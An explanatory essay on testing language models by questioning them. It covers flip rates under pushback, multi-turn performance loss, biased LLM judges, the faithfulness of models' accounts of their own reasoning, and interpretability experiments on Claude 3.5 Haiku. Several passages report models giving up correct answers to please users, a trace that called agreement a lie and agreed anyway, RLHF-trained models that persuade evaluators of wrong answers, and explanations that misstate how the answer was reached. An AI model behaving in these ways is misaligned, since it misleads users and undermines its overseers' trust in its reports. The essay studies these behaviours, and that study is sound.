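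| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 (8%) | 12 (9%) | 14 (19%) | 18 (14%) |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same score at first. After being asked "Are you sure?", Claude had 132 right answers to GPT-5.2's 67. After being told "You are wrong!", GPT-5.2 had 114 to Claude's 49. Two interviewers who challenged the models in these different ways would have disagreed about which was better at mathematics.

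The rates also depend on the questions. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-5.2 dropped only 4 of its 20 right answers (20 per cent) when asked "Are you sure?", though 20 answers is a small sample. Some kinds of pressure have little effect on strong models. *PARROT* (2025) reports that advanced models followed a false claim made with authority in at most 11 per cent of cases, and GPT-5 in 4 per cent.

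In the largest comparison of wordings, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with eleven frontier models about 760,000 times, changing one line of the user's message at a time. On 240 short moral stories, GPT-5 mini's verdicts shifted by 38.1 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion, but by only 4.7 when the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another. Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted less under a stated opinion (13.1 points) than under a dispute (21.7). Across the models, the ranking by shift under stated opinions was unrelated to the ranking under disputes (an average correlation of −0.01). Claude Opus 5 barely shifted under either. Nine of the eleven models ran without visible reasoning, so the shifts might be smaller for models that think before they reply.

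Longer pressure works better than a single challenge. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a mistaken user who never gave in and wrote a new objection to each reply, for up to 25 turns. In one conversation, the user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but agreed with the user at the twelfth turn.

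The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the false claim as its own, on 100 questions that rested on a false assumption. The figures include 2 to 8 questions per model where the model didn't give the correct position at the start.

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
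| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

Objections written in reply to the model's last answer produced substantially more of these collapses than objections scripted in advance. Su and colleagues found little benefit from adaptive questions when a model interviewed people. Here adapting the objections clearly made a difference, but it did so by changing the model's answers.

### Two flip rates instead of one

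An interviewer can find out whether a model's doubt follows its errors by giving the same neutral challenge after every answer, such as "Please check that and give your final answer." The interviewer then counts changes separately for right and wrong first answers. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 questions right:

| | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | All answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
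| Model A | 6 of 60 (10%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 30% |
| Model B | 18 of 60 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 30% |

A single flip rate can't tell these models apart. But a change of answer means something different in each. If q is the share of first answers that were wrong, w the flip rate after wrong answers and r the flip rate after right ones, then:

share of changed answers that were wrong = qw / (qw + (1 − q)r)

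When model A backs down, its original answer was wrong 80 per cent of the time (0.24/0.30). For model B the figure is 40 per cent (0.12/0.30), which is the same as the share of all its answers that were wrong before the challenge. Model B is merely complying, so its backing down doesn't help us find its errors.

All ten models in the 2023 experiment changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3 per cent of its wrong answers and 10.4 per cent of its right ones, so a change was fairly informative about whether the original answer was wrong. Claude 1.3 changed 71.4 per cent of its wrong answers and 59.9 per cent of its right ones, which is mostly compliance. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, because it started with about 88 right answers out of 100. Changing 10.4 per cent of those loses about nine, while changing 30.3 per cent of the other twelve can correct fewer than four.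 A fall in accuracy after a challenge is therefore weak evidence that a model gives in regardless of whether its answer was right.

The 2026 figures for GPT-5.2 look much worse, but they don't include the full flip rate for wrong answers, because Saadat and Nemzer counted only those that became right and not those that changed to another wrong answer. GPT-5.2 might have changed far more than 9 per cent of its wrong answers. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) has the same problem. It reports that identical pushback overturned about 42 per cent of right answers but corrected only 12 to 14 per cent of wrong ones. The missing flips don't matter for Gemini 3 Pro, because the 23 per cent of wrong answers it corrected is already far more than the 1 per cent of right answers it lost.

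Flip rates need a baseline even when they are reported separately for right and wrong first answers, because models give different answers to the same question by chance. For example, a model might get a true-or-false question right 70 per cent of the time. If it simply answers afresh when challenged, it will change a right first answer 30 per cent of the time and a wrong one 70 per cent of the time. It would then seem that the challenge made the model doubt its wrong answers more than its right ones, even though the challenge had no effect.

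Huang and Zhang reran every conversation without the challenge and subtracted the answer changes that happened anyway. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26 per cent of its answers without being challenged. After the subtraction, an opposing opinion made Claude Sonnet 4.6 change its wrong answers more often than its right ones, by 51 percentage points. Haiku 4.5 instead changed its right answers more often than its wrong ones, by 16.5 points.

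This may be because Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a calculation in only 15 per cent of its replies when nobody pressed it, but in 70 to 91 per cent under most of the polite challenges, while Haiku 4.5 mostly switched sides without showing any working. An interviewer can therefore learn more from whether a model reworks the problem than from whether it changes its answer.

A model that never changed an answer would have two flip rates of zero, but it would also never correct a mistake. Sinha (2026), in *SycoBench-600*, measures whether models accept correct suggestions and resist wrong ones, and finds that being willing to update doesn't make a model selective. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training a model not to give in can also make it worse at responding to real evidence. It helps to follow the neutral challenge with a relevant fact and see whether the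 model can use it.

### Does giving in mean that the model didn't know?

A counterargument seems to test understanding better than a simple expression of doubt, since someone who understands the subject should be able to find the flaw in it. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong answers to MMLU questions, then showed these to models that had answered correctly, without adding that the model was mistaken. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3.5-35B still abandoned 17.5 per cent of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3 per cent.

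Poor understanding must explain some of this, but not all of it. When the researchers added a note that the model had written the argument in an earlier session, every model gave in more often, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B, even though the argument was no better than before. Nikeghbal and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kim and Khashabi, in which models often gave in to a counterargument in conversation even though they could pick the correct response when they saw both side by side.

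A model can concede a point without having lost the right answer. Tang and colleagues found that in 50 to 89 per cent of the collapses they analysed, the reasoning trace, which is the text some models write before they reply, still contained the correct position. In its trace about the traffic lights, DeepSeek described agreement as a lie and planned a correction, but left the correction out of its reply.

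On the other hand, pressure does reveal questions on which a model is undecided. Huang and Zhang asked each model for its verdict on every moral story 21 times. A mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on stories where the verdicts were well divided than on stories where all 21 agreed. But all 21 agreed on most stories, and those stories still accounted for about half the total effect in the three models that were most affected by opinions. A concession is therefore a reason to ask the question again in a new conversation. If the model returns to the right answer, the pressure changed its answer without removing its knowledge.

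*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview grew more confident in an answer when they could see that they had chosen it. The same models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. An interviewer might therefore see a model keep its answer or abandon it, depending on what the follow-up contains.

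### When a problem arrives in pieces

A model can score lower in conversation even when nobody disputes its answers. In one word problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If an interviewer leaves the melting until a later message, the model may answer "three hours" first, and may then try to adjust that answer instead of starting again.

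Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 benchmark tasks into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The 15 models tested scored 39 per cent lower on average than when they got the whole task at once. The scoring favoured the conversations, because each one ended as soon as any attempt was correct.

When the models got the same pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so neither the rewording nor lost information can explain much of the fall. The researchers also ran every task ten times. Performance in the best runs fell by 16 per cent, while the gap between a model's best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often still solve the problem, but whether they did varied widely between conversations.

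Newer models have the same weakness. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated the test on four of the six tasks, with the pieces in a logical order because the earlier order could be confusing. GPT-5.2's average score fell from about 91 per cent to 48.5. (The paper gives the starting average as 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1.) The average for a DeepSeek model that reasons before answering fell from 94.7 to 60.8.

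Liu and colleagues argue that models do poorly because they misread users' intentions, not because they lack ability. For example, a model may take the user's next message as approval of its last guess. As evidence, they report that GPT-5.2's score rose to 72.6 per cent when another language model first rewrote the conversation as one complete request.

They go further and argue that larger models and better training can't solve the problem alone, because the conversation lacks the information needed. This is less convincing, since by the last turn these conversations contain all of that information, which is why the single list works so well. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, also trained small models to handle a task given in pieces as they handled the same task given whole, and recovered 92 to 100 per cent of the single-message performance. The training used no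 stronger model as a teacher, so it probably brought out an ability the models already had.

Most of the loss thus seems to come from models handling conversation poorly. Whether it should count against a model depends on the interview's purpose. A company that wants an assistant for customers who explain themselves badly should count all of it. For someone testing whether a model understands rates of change, the loss comes from what Messick called irrelevant difficulty.

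When a problem is given in stages, repeating all of it at the end recovers only part of the lost performance. On four tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6 per cent, compared with 90.9 per cent when it got all the pieces in one message. An interviewer who has given a problem in stages should put the full version to the model in a new conversation before concluding that the model can't solve it.

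### Convincing answers and biased judges

The interviewer is the other source of error, because a fluent explanation can sway the person questioning a model. Training may make this worse, since developers commonly train chat models on human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that when the reward only approximated correctness, models learned to persuade human evaluators even when their answers were wrong.

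In another experiment, the researchers rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed all their tests. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, so evaluators tended to mark themselves as unsure. People could believe a wrong answer with a good explanation and doubt a right answer with a bad one, so their approval was a poor guide to correctness.

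LLM judges read faster than people and don't get tired, but they can be biased by the order in which answers appear. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested several by showing them pairs of answers in both orders. They gave the same verdict both times in only 60.3 per cent of the English comparisons. In 18.9 per cent they chose whichever answer came first both times, and in 2.2 per cent whichever came second.

They also tended to prefer longer answers. When people rated two answers as equal and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer one 68.7 per cent of the time, ranging from 53.6 per cent in Yoruba to 79.4 in Spanish. This preference varies between judges. Compared with people, GPT-4o mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points, while Qwen2.5-7B slightly favoured shorter ones. Kim and colleagues report less length bias in their automated interviews. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026)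 cites a study in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as LLM ones.

Judges may also favour their own style. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges handling both images and text tended to give their own answers higher marks. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge's own answers may be better, so high marks alone don't prove bias. Tasks with checkable answers can separate the two explanations. The preference may extend to related models, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work in which judges favoured models from their own family.

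### Which defences have evidence behind them?

Fairly good evidence supports wording challenges to a model neutrally. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) compared objections that named an alternative answer with otherwise identical objections that didn't. In three small open models, naming an alternative raised the share of replies that matched it by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2 kept all their right answers when given criticism of the reasoning, once the researchers removed the hint that the answer was wrong. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) reports that having the model take a third-person perspective reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8 per cent in debates.

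But even "Are you sure?", which suggests no particular answer, led GPT-5.2 to abandon more than half of its correct answers in one test. Interviewers therefore need to challenge every answer as well as use mild wording. Using a questioner who doesn't know the answers, as Pfungst did, also helps because such a questioner can't press harder on the wrong ones. A fixed script prevents this too. The GPT-4o interviewer in Kim's experiments, by contrast, was given the solution.

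Calculating the two flip rates requires an answer key, and writing it beforehand stops a persuasive explanation from changing the standard. Gupta and colleagues matched multiple-choice answers exactly, so they needed no judge. For free answers they needed an LLM judge, which they checked against four people on 48 replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge agreed with the majority at 0.70, compared with 0.63 between pairs of people. That is reassuring about the judge, but it also shows how much people disagree about whether a model has given in.

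*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels showing who wrote an answer bias the marks. Blind grading removes this influence, and Saadat and Nemzer graded by hand without knowing which model had answered. However, a blind grader can still be influenced by an answer's length, style or position. To control for position, the grader has to see each pair in both orders and set aside verdicts that change.

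The case for repeated runs is the strongest, given gaps of 50 points between conversations about the same task. If a model abandons a particular right answer in one run out of five, a single run will miss this 80 per cent of the time, five runs 33 per cent and ten runs 11 per cent. Always taking the model's most likely reply would miss it every time, because the most likely reply is to keep the right answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore drew 20 replies for each question. In the conversations that gave tasks in pieces, gaps of about 30 points remained even with randomness at its lowest setting.

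Using several interviewers can reveal more weak spots if they use different arguments and press in different ways. In *Who Flips?*, the model under challenge accounted for 76.7 per cent of the variation in flip rates and the model that wrote the argument for only 12.0 per cent, so changing which model writes the arguments has little effect on the average. But choosing the most effective argument for each question, from whichever model had written it, raised flip rates by up to 23.6 points over a model's own arguments. The type of pressure should vary too, because three interviewers who all say "I think the opposite" would miss a model that changes its answer only when someone expresses doubt without asserting the opposite. A panel of judges, like a single judge, needs to see the answers in both orders, since all of them may prefer whichever comes first.

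## What does a model's account of its own reasoning prove?

After a model has answered a question, an interviewer may want an explanation as well. Three common requests sound alike but test different things. Suppose a model has just said that 36 + 59 is 95:

- **"Why is this true?"** tests knowledge of the subject. Any valid argument will do, such as 30 + 50 = 80, 6 + 9 = 15 and 80 + 15 = 95, even if the model got its answer some other way.
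- **"How did you get it?"** tests self-knowledge. The model has to describe what it actually did, so a flawless proof can be a false answer.
- **"What would change the answer?"** tests transfer. The model might reply that adding 58 instead would give 94.

Asking a model "what would change *your* answer?" also tests its self-knowledge, because it has to predict its own behaviour, including its mistakes. The interviewer can check the prediction by making the change and asking the question again in a new conversation.

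Erlwanger mostly asked Benny how he got his answers. This worked because Benny described his method accurately, even though he didn't understand decimals. A model can understand a subject and still give an inaccurate account of how it got its answers.

### Carrying the 1

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They looked for "features", patterns of activity inside the network that often correspond to something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 6". Haiku worked along two paths at the same time:

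1. One path estimated the size of the sum. It added something near 36 to something near 60 and got a sum near 92.
2. The other path found the last digit. It looked up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together determine the answer. But when the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too, and found the same features as before.

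Lindsey and colleagues think that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many explanations of the carrying method, so it learned to write one. It developed its own way of adding as training adjusted the network to improve its predictions, and no textbook describes that method. Other models don't seem to add the schoolbook way either. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating this helix. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works with numbers arranged in circles.

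Haiku's false account doesn't show that it can't add. The feature for 6 + 9 also became active in texts where nobody had asked for a sum. In one list of references, Haiku had to supply the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Haiku also used the 6 + 9 feature in a table of astronomical measurements. Its use of the feature in such different contexts is good evidence that it can add, and its mistaken account of carrying does little to weaken that evidence.

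People can also do things well and describe them wrongly. Many cyclists would say they turn left by steering left, but they first steer slightly to the right, which tips the bicycle into the turn.

Haiku may also have treated "how did you get that?" as a request to show its working, which is what a teacher would usually mean. Its reply correctly explained why the answer is right. That is enough for an interviewer testing arithmetic, but it misleads one who wants to know how the model works.

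### Do explanations help to predict answers?

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. The usual test is to plant a hint, such as a remark that the answer is probably B, and see whether a model that switches to B mentions the remark. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently followed the hint and left it out of their reasoning. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points to later work arguing that leaving out the hint may just mean that the written reasoning is incomplete. Strong models also follow planted hints less often now, so the test has fewer cases to examine.

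Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead measured whether an explanation helps somebody predict what the model will do next:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar patient from the same data, who differs in one or two respects, such as age.
3. A second model predicts what the first will answer about the new patient, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it.
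4. The first model answers, and the researchers check both predictions.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 80 per cent with it, the gain is 0.10 out of a possible 0.30, or 33 per cent.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Five models, some of them among the 18, predicted the tested models' answers. Explanations improved the predictions for every tested model, with average gains between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent, so the best explanations fixed about a third of the wrong predictions. No explanation could have fixed them all, because models sometimes give different answers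 to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, knowing its most likely answer to every question would have produced a gain of 77.8 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent from its explanations.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations, depending on the model, were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle was reasonable, but it didn't decide the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

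A model's explanation may be useful and still contain little self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues tested this in five model families (GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3) by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0 to 33.2 per cent for Gemma 3. Across the five families, the replacements kept about 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit, even though they came from models with no access to how the first model had reached its answer. Most of what these explanations convey must therefore be knowledge of the subject, such as how a sensible judge would weigh the case.

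Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.7 to 4.3 points to a model's privileged access to itself. That may be right, but the model's general tendencies could also account for them. A model that generally gives a lot of weight to chest pain will both diagnose and explain that way, even if it can't observe its own reasoning.

The gain from explanations also varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8 per cent on diabetes and 6.0 per cent on moral dilemmas. All the main tasks were yes-or-no choices, and none gave the model an obvious reason to hide its motives. The results support reading a model's explanations, but also trying a similar case before relying on any one of them.

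*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten open-weight models could show what would change their answers. Each model labelled a film review as positive or negative, tried to reverse its own verdict with as small an edit as possible, and then labelled the edited version. The models did the same with pairs of sentences, judging whether one followed from the other. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The smallest and largest models were about six doublings apart, so the trend has to flatten out soon, because the rate can't exceed 100%.

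When Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to identify the decisive words before making their edits, the edits got smaller and stayed closer to the passages that people had marked as important, but they reversed the model's verdict less often. An interviewer who asks for the key reasons first may therefore get an account that is more convincing but less true of the model.

This test also mixes self-knowledge with ordinary knowledge of the subject. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" in a film review would reverse almost anyone's judgment of whether the review is positive. An edit that changes this model's answer but not other models' answers would be stronger evidence of self-knowledge.

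Reasoning that a model writes before it answers is more likely to be faithful, because the model can use it to reach its answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes research in which the written steps influenced answers more on problems that needed a lot of computation, and in models trained specifically to reason. On easier questions, a model may settle on its answer early and keep writing, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* calls "performative" reasoning. An interviewer can therefore learn more from the steps a model writes for a long problem than from those it writes for a simple factual question.

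Developers don't yet publish enough to compare how faithfully their models describe their own reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both report some tests of faithfulness but use different methods, and no leading developer reports a comprehensive set.

### Turing, Block and Dennett on questioning

An examiner can learn a lot about a candidate's understanding without asking how their mind works. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He compared it to an oral examination, which can show whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

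In Turing's example, the candidate has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Dickens's Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The candidate answers that "a winter's day" means a typical winter's day.

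The examiner mostly asks what would happen if a word in the sonnet changed, and never asks how the candidate wrote it. The questions also build on earlier replies, so somebody who had memorised the sonnet and one commentary would soon be stuck.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that gives sensible answers without understanding anything. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one side's replies are all sensible. When the examiner types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that start with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the examiner types C, the machine finds the conversations that start with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

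Block describes a machine that always has a good reply, provided its programmers have done their work. He says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because people thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones's brilliant moves are no evidence of how well he plays chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself shows its lack of intelligence, so nobody needs to appeal to its inner process.

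Block answers the objection that nobody could build his machine by saying that it only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. He assumes, arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation has 100 sentences. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

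In the 1985 essay "Can Machines Think?", the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a short Turing test is enough in practice if the examiner can ask about anything, because no machine could feasibly store all the replies it would need. A mailing-list post by Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, quotes his conclusion that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used".

Block's own numbers show how short the examination could be. A thriftier version of his machine stores just one reply to each thing the examiner might type. After k questions, it still needs about this many replies:

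(10¹⁵)ᵏ = 10¹⁵ᵏ

For six questions that is 10⁹⁰, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Block and Dennett can both be right. Block shows that sensible replies don't guarantee understanding, while Dennett gives a good reason to treat them as strong evidence of it if the examiner's questions are hard to anticipate. Turing's game demands less of the judge than Dennett's condition does. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes Turing's threshold as an average judge having less than a 70 per cent chance of picking out the machine after five minutes. Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) describes continuing disagreement over whether language models have passed Turing's test and whether passing would show that they think.

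The counting argument also rules out only a machine that stores everything. Block suggests a hybrid with a smaller store and "a bag of tricks", like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's program that imitated a psychiatrist. The program was about 200 lines long and mainly spotted key words. If somebody typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it could respond with a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. People who set out to test the program usually saw through it quickly, which supports Dennett's condition that the examiner must use the test well.

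### A candidate that has read the examination

Language models are trained on a large share of all published text, but even a training set of 100 trillion (10¹⁴) words is negligible next to the 10⁹⁰ figure for Block's machine. However, examiners tend to repeat questions other people have asked instead of choosing at random from all possible questions. The repeated questions are often in print, with good answers.

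Turing's dialogue about the summer's day has been in print since 1950, so a model could give the candidate's answers from memory, including the point about "a typical winter's day". A student who had memorized one commentary would struggle when the examiner moved beyond it, but a model may have been trained on hundreds. Dennett's argument therefore still holds for unfamiliar questions, but it gives little protection against memorized answers to familiar ones. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that it is hard to know whether a model has encountered a particular test before, so the examiner often can't tell which kind of question they are asking.

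The same work gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12. The table can't supply 13 × 12, so asking for that product tests whether a system has a method or only stored answers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a network that moved from stored answers to a method while learning modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The network first memorised the sums in its training data, then learned a general procedure, and then removed the memorised answers. Examiners who tested it only on sums from the training data could have missed the change.

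Memorisation can be part of a good method, too. Haiku has memorised the table of one-digit sums, as many people have. Even if it stores all 100 pairs of digits separately, the table helps it with all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. That is different from storing 10,000 answers, but an examiner who sees only the correct sums can't tell which method the model used.

### Reading a representation and changing it

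Researchers who can look inside a model have another way to tell whether it recalled an answer or worked it out. They read out what the network represents at some point in its computation, then alter that representation to see whether the answer changes. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains why the second step matters. A readout shows what information is present, but the model may not use that information, and later stages of the network may overwrite it.

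Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Haiku correctly answered Austin. It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it might just have learned that "Dallas", "state" and "capital" go with "Austin".

1. **Reading.** Features for Texas were active, although the sentence doesn't mention Texas.
2. **Suppressing.** When the researchers suppressed the features for Dallas, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.
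3. **Replacing.** They ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the features for California. Then they went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed Texas and activated California instead. Haiku answered "Sacramento".

A stored link between Dallas and Austin can't explain the last result, because "Dallas" was still in the sentence. Haiku must have been using the state as a step towards the answer. An interviewer couldn't have learned this by asking about Oakland directly, because Haiku could have reached the correct answer, "Sacramento", by reasoning or from memory. The researchers also found a direct link from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two steps, so the answer came partly from memory and partly from reasoning.

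This kind of evidence can also confirm a model's account of itself. In one example, a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen. When asked which other symptom to check for, Haiku chose visual disturbances and explained that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia were active before it answered, although nobody had mentioned the condition. When researchers suppressed those features, Haiku instead asked about decreased appetite, which fits a gall-bladder problem. The reason Haiku gave was therefore real, unlike its story about carrying the 1, but an interviewer could not have known this from the wording of the two explanations.

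The method has limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Even in those cases, they traced only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They found the features with a simplified copy of the network, then grouped and named them by hand, so some labels may be wrong. The experiments on the real model partly guard against this, but altering a network can push it into states it would never reach by itself. Swapping in a place that wasn't an American state sometimes required a stronger intervention than swapping in California.

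Tracing also covers only one answer at a time. The Dallas experiment shows that Haiku combined two facts once, but a tester still has to ask it about the other states to learn whether it can do so for all fifty. Outside testers can rarely run tracing experiments, because they have no access to the internals of closed models.

There is also no agreed standard for which internal processes amount to understanding. Block thought that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing, which his machine clearly lacks, but he admitted he couldn't say much about what that richness is.

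## Do interviews predict a model's real work better than benchmarks do?

A company that wants a model to answer its customers' emails needs to predict how well the model will do the work, and it can do so without settling Block's question. In November 2025 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, advised companies to make that prediction much as they would for a job applicant. His advice appeared in *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, an essay in his newsletter, One Useful Thing.

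Mollick doubts that individual benchmarks help much with this choice. MMLU-Pro includes questions about the average cranial capacity of *Homo erectus* and the place named in the title of a live album by Cheap Trick, and he has no idea what a right answer shows. He accepts that benchmarks together seem to measure some underlying ability. But few good ones cover writing, business advice or empathy, and none covers a particular company's work.

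He recommends that the company write realistic scenarios from its own work, run each one several times, have experts grade the results and compare the models head to head. The company should repeat this several times a year, as new models come out. Nobody in this procedure asks a question that depends on the model's last answer. A psychologist who studies hiring would call most of the procedure a work sample. The rest, in which the model gives opinions on business questions, is closer to a situational judgment test.

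For his own judgment test, Mollick pitched a company that delivers guacamole by drone and asked each model ten times to rate the idea's viability from 1 to 10. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but the models differed widely. Grok and Microsoft Copilot rated the idea highly, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 rated it lower, and Mollick would have given it a 2 at most. He points out that a model that always rates ideas three or four points higher than another will keep steering a company in a different direction.

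Ten similar ratings are evidence of reliability, but they can't show which model has better judgment, because nobody knows how the company would have done. A single pitch also isn't enough to distinguish poor judgment from generous scoring. Suppose one model rates three pitches 9, 7 and 5, and another rates them 6, 4 and 2. The order is the same, so a company that funds only its best idea would get the same advice from either model. A company that funds everything rated above 4 would fund three pitches on the first model's advice and one on the second's. A better test would use dozens of pitches with known outcomes, each too recent or too obscure for the models to have read about.

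### GDPval and its graders

Mollick's best example of testing on real work is OpenAI's GDPval. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) draws its 1,320 tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy, and the answers are documents, spreadsheets, presentations and the like. Mollick says the tasks take a human expert four to seven hours on average.

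Other experts then compare a model's work with a person's. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the grader sees the task and both pieces of work, and ranks them without knowing which one a model produced. The result is a win, a tie or a loss for the model. Mollick says each comparison took over an hour.

The best model in the original results, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of its comparisons. In updated results, the top model reached about 74 per cent. This measure makes models look slightly better than they are, because it counts every tie in their favour. If two equally good workers tie in 20 per cent of comparisons, each wins 40 per cent and scores 60 per cent on wins plus ties. With the same share of ties, a model that scored 50 per cent would win 30 per cent of its comparisons and lose 50 per cent.

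Mollick also reads GDPval as showing which model suits which job, with ChatGPT the better sales manager and Claude the better financial adviser. The full set has 30 tasks for each occupation, and the 220 tasks that OpenAI published include five for each, which are small samples for this comparison. For a model that wins about half the time, the standard error is roughly 9 percentage points with 30 tasks and 22 with five, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

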